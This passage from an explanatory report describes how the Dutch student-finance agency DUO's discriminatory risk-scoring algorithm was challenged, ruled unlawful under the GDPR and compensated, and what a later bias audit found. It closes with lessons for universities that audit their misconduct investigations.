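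After June 2023, DUO chose students at random and let them provide more information after a visit. It withdrew the grant in 0.54% of the cases it investigated, compared with nearly 4% in the random samples of 2014 and 2017. The chance to explain may have cleared many students, but the comparison can't show how many, because the group receiving grants had also changed.

More than 6,000 students objected afterwards, and about one in five succeeded. Students won a quarter of the almost 1,500 court cases. Algorithm Audit found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background, so this step seems to have added no bias. But an objection could correct only one student's result, and until October 2024 courts apparently did not examine how DUO had chosen the student. That month a district court cancelled a decision because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the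 student.

### The regulator's finding and the compensation

The minister of education stopped the use of the score in June 2023, after journalists reported that nearly all the students 32 lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. In March 2024 he and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. Two months later, when the figures from Statistics Netherlands arrived, he wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought" (quoted in *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, Erasmus Magazine).

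The Dutch data protection authority published its decision in November 2024. It found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification for treating students differently, according to DataGuidance's summary, *Netherlands*. This broke the GDPR's basic requirement that organisations process personal data lawfully and fairly. The same month, the government announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the compensation plan at €61 million and the number of students who had received a score at more than 350,000.

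The authority's finding, as summarised, concerned unjustified distinctions between students, not a lack of human review. Amnesty International thought too little was known to say whether DUO had also breached Article 22, and was unsure whether the AI Act would cover such a simple algorithm. If it doesn't, the duty to guard against automation bias would not apply to a system like DUO's.

Although universities rarely send inspectors to students' homes, a misconduct investigation could follow the same sequence as at DUO, where software ranks people, staff choose from the top of the list and the student then has to prove her innocence. Many universities also lack data on students' ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues tested a tool for this situation, which groups people by other characteristics and looks for groups that an algorithm treats differently. The tool identified a group of 35,042 students,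 half of whom the score had classed as high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two groups. An estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

The tool could have prompted someone at DUO to ask questions years earlier. However, Holstege and colleagues applied it to the risk classifications, not to the choices staff made afterwards. A university that audited only its software could miss most of a problem like DUO's. It would also need to record whom its staff selected and why, and run the same comparison on those decisions.
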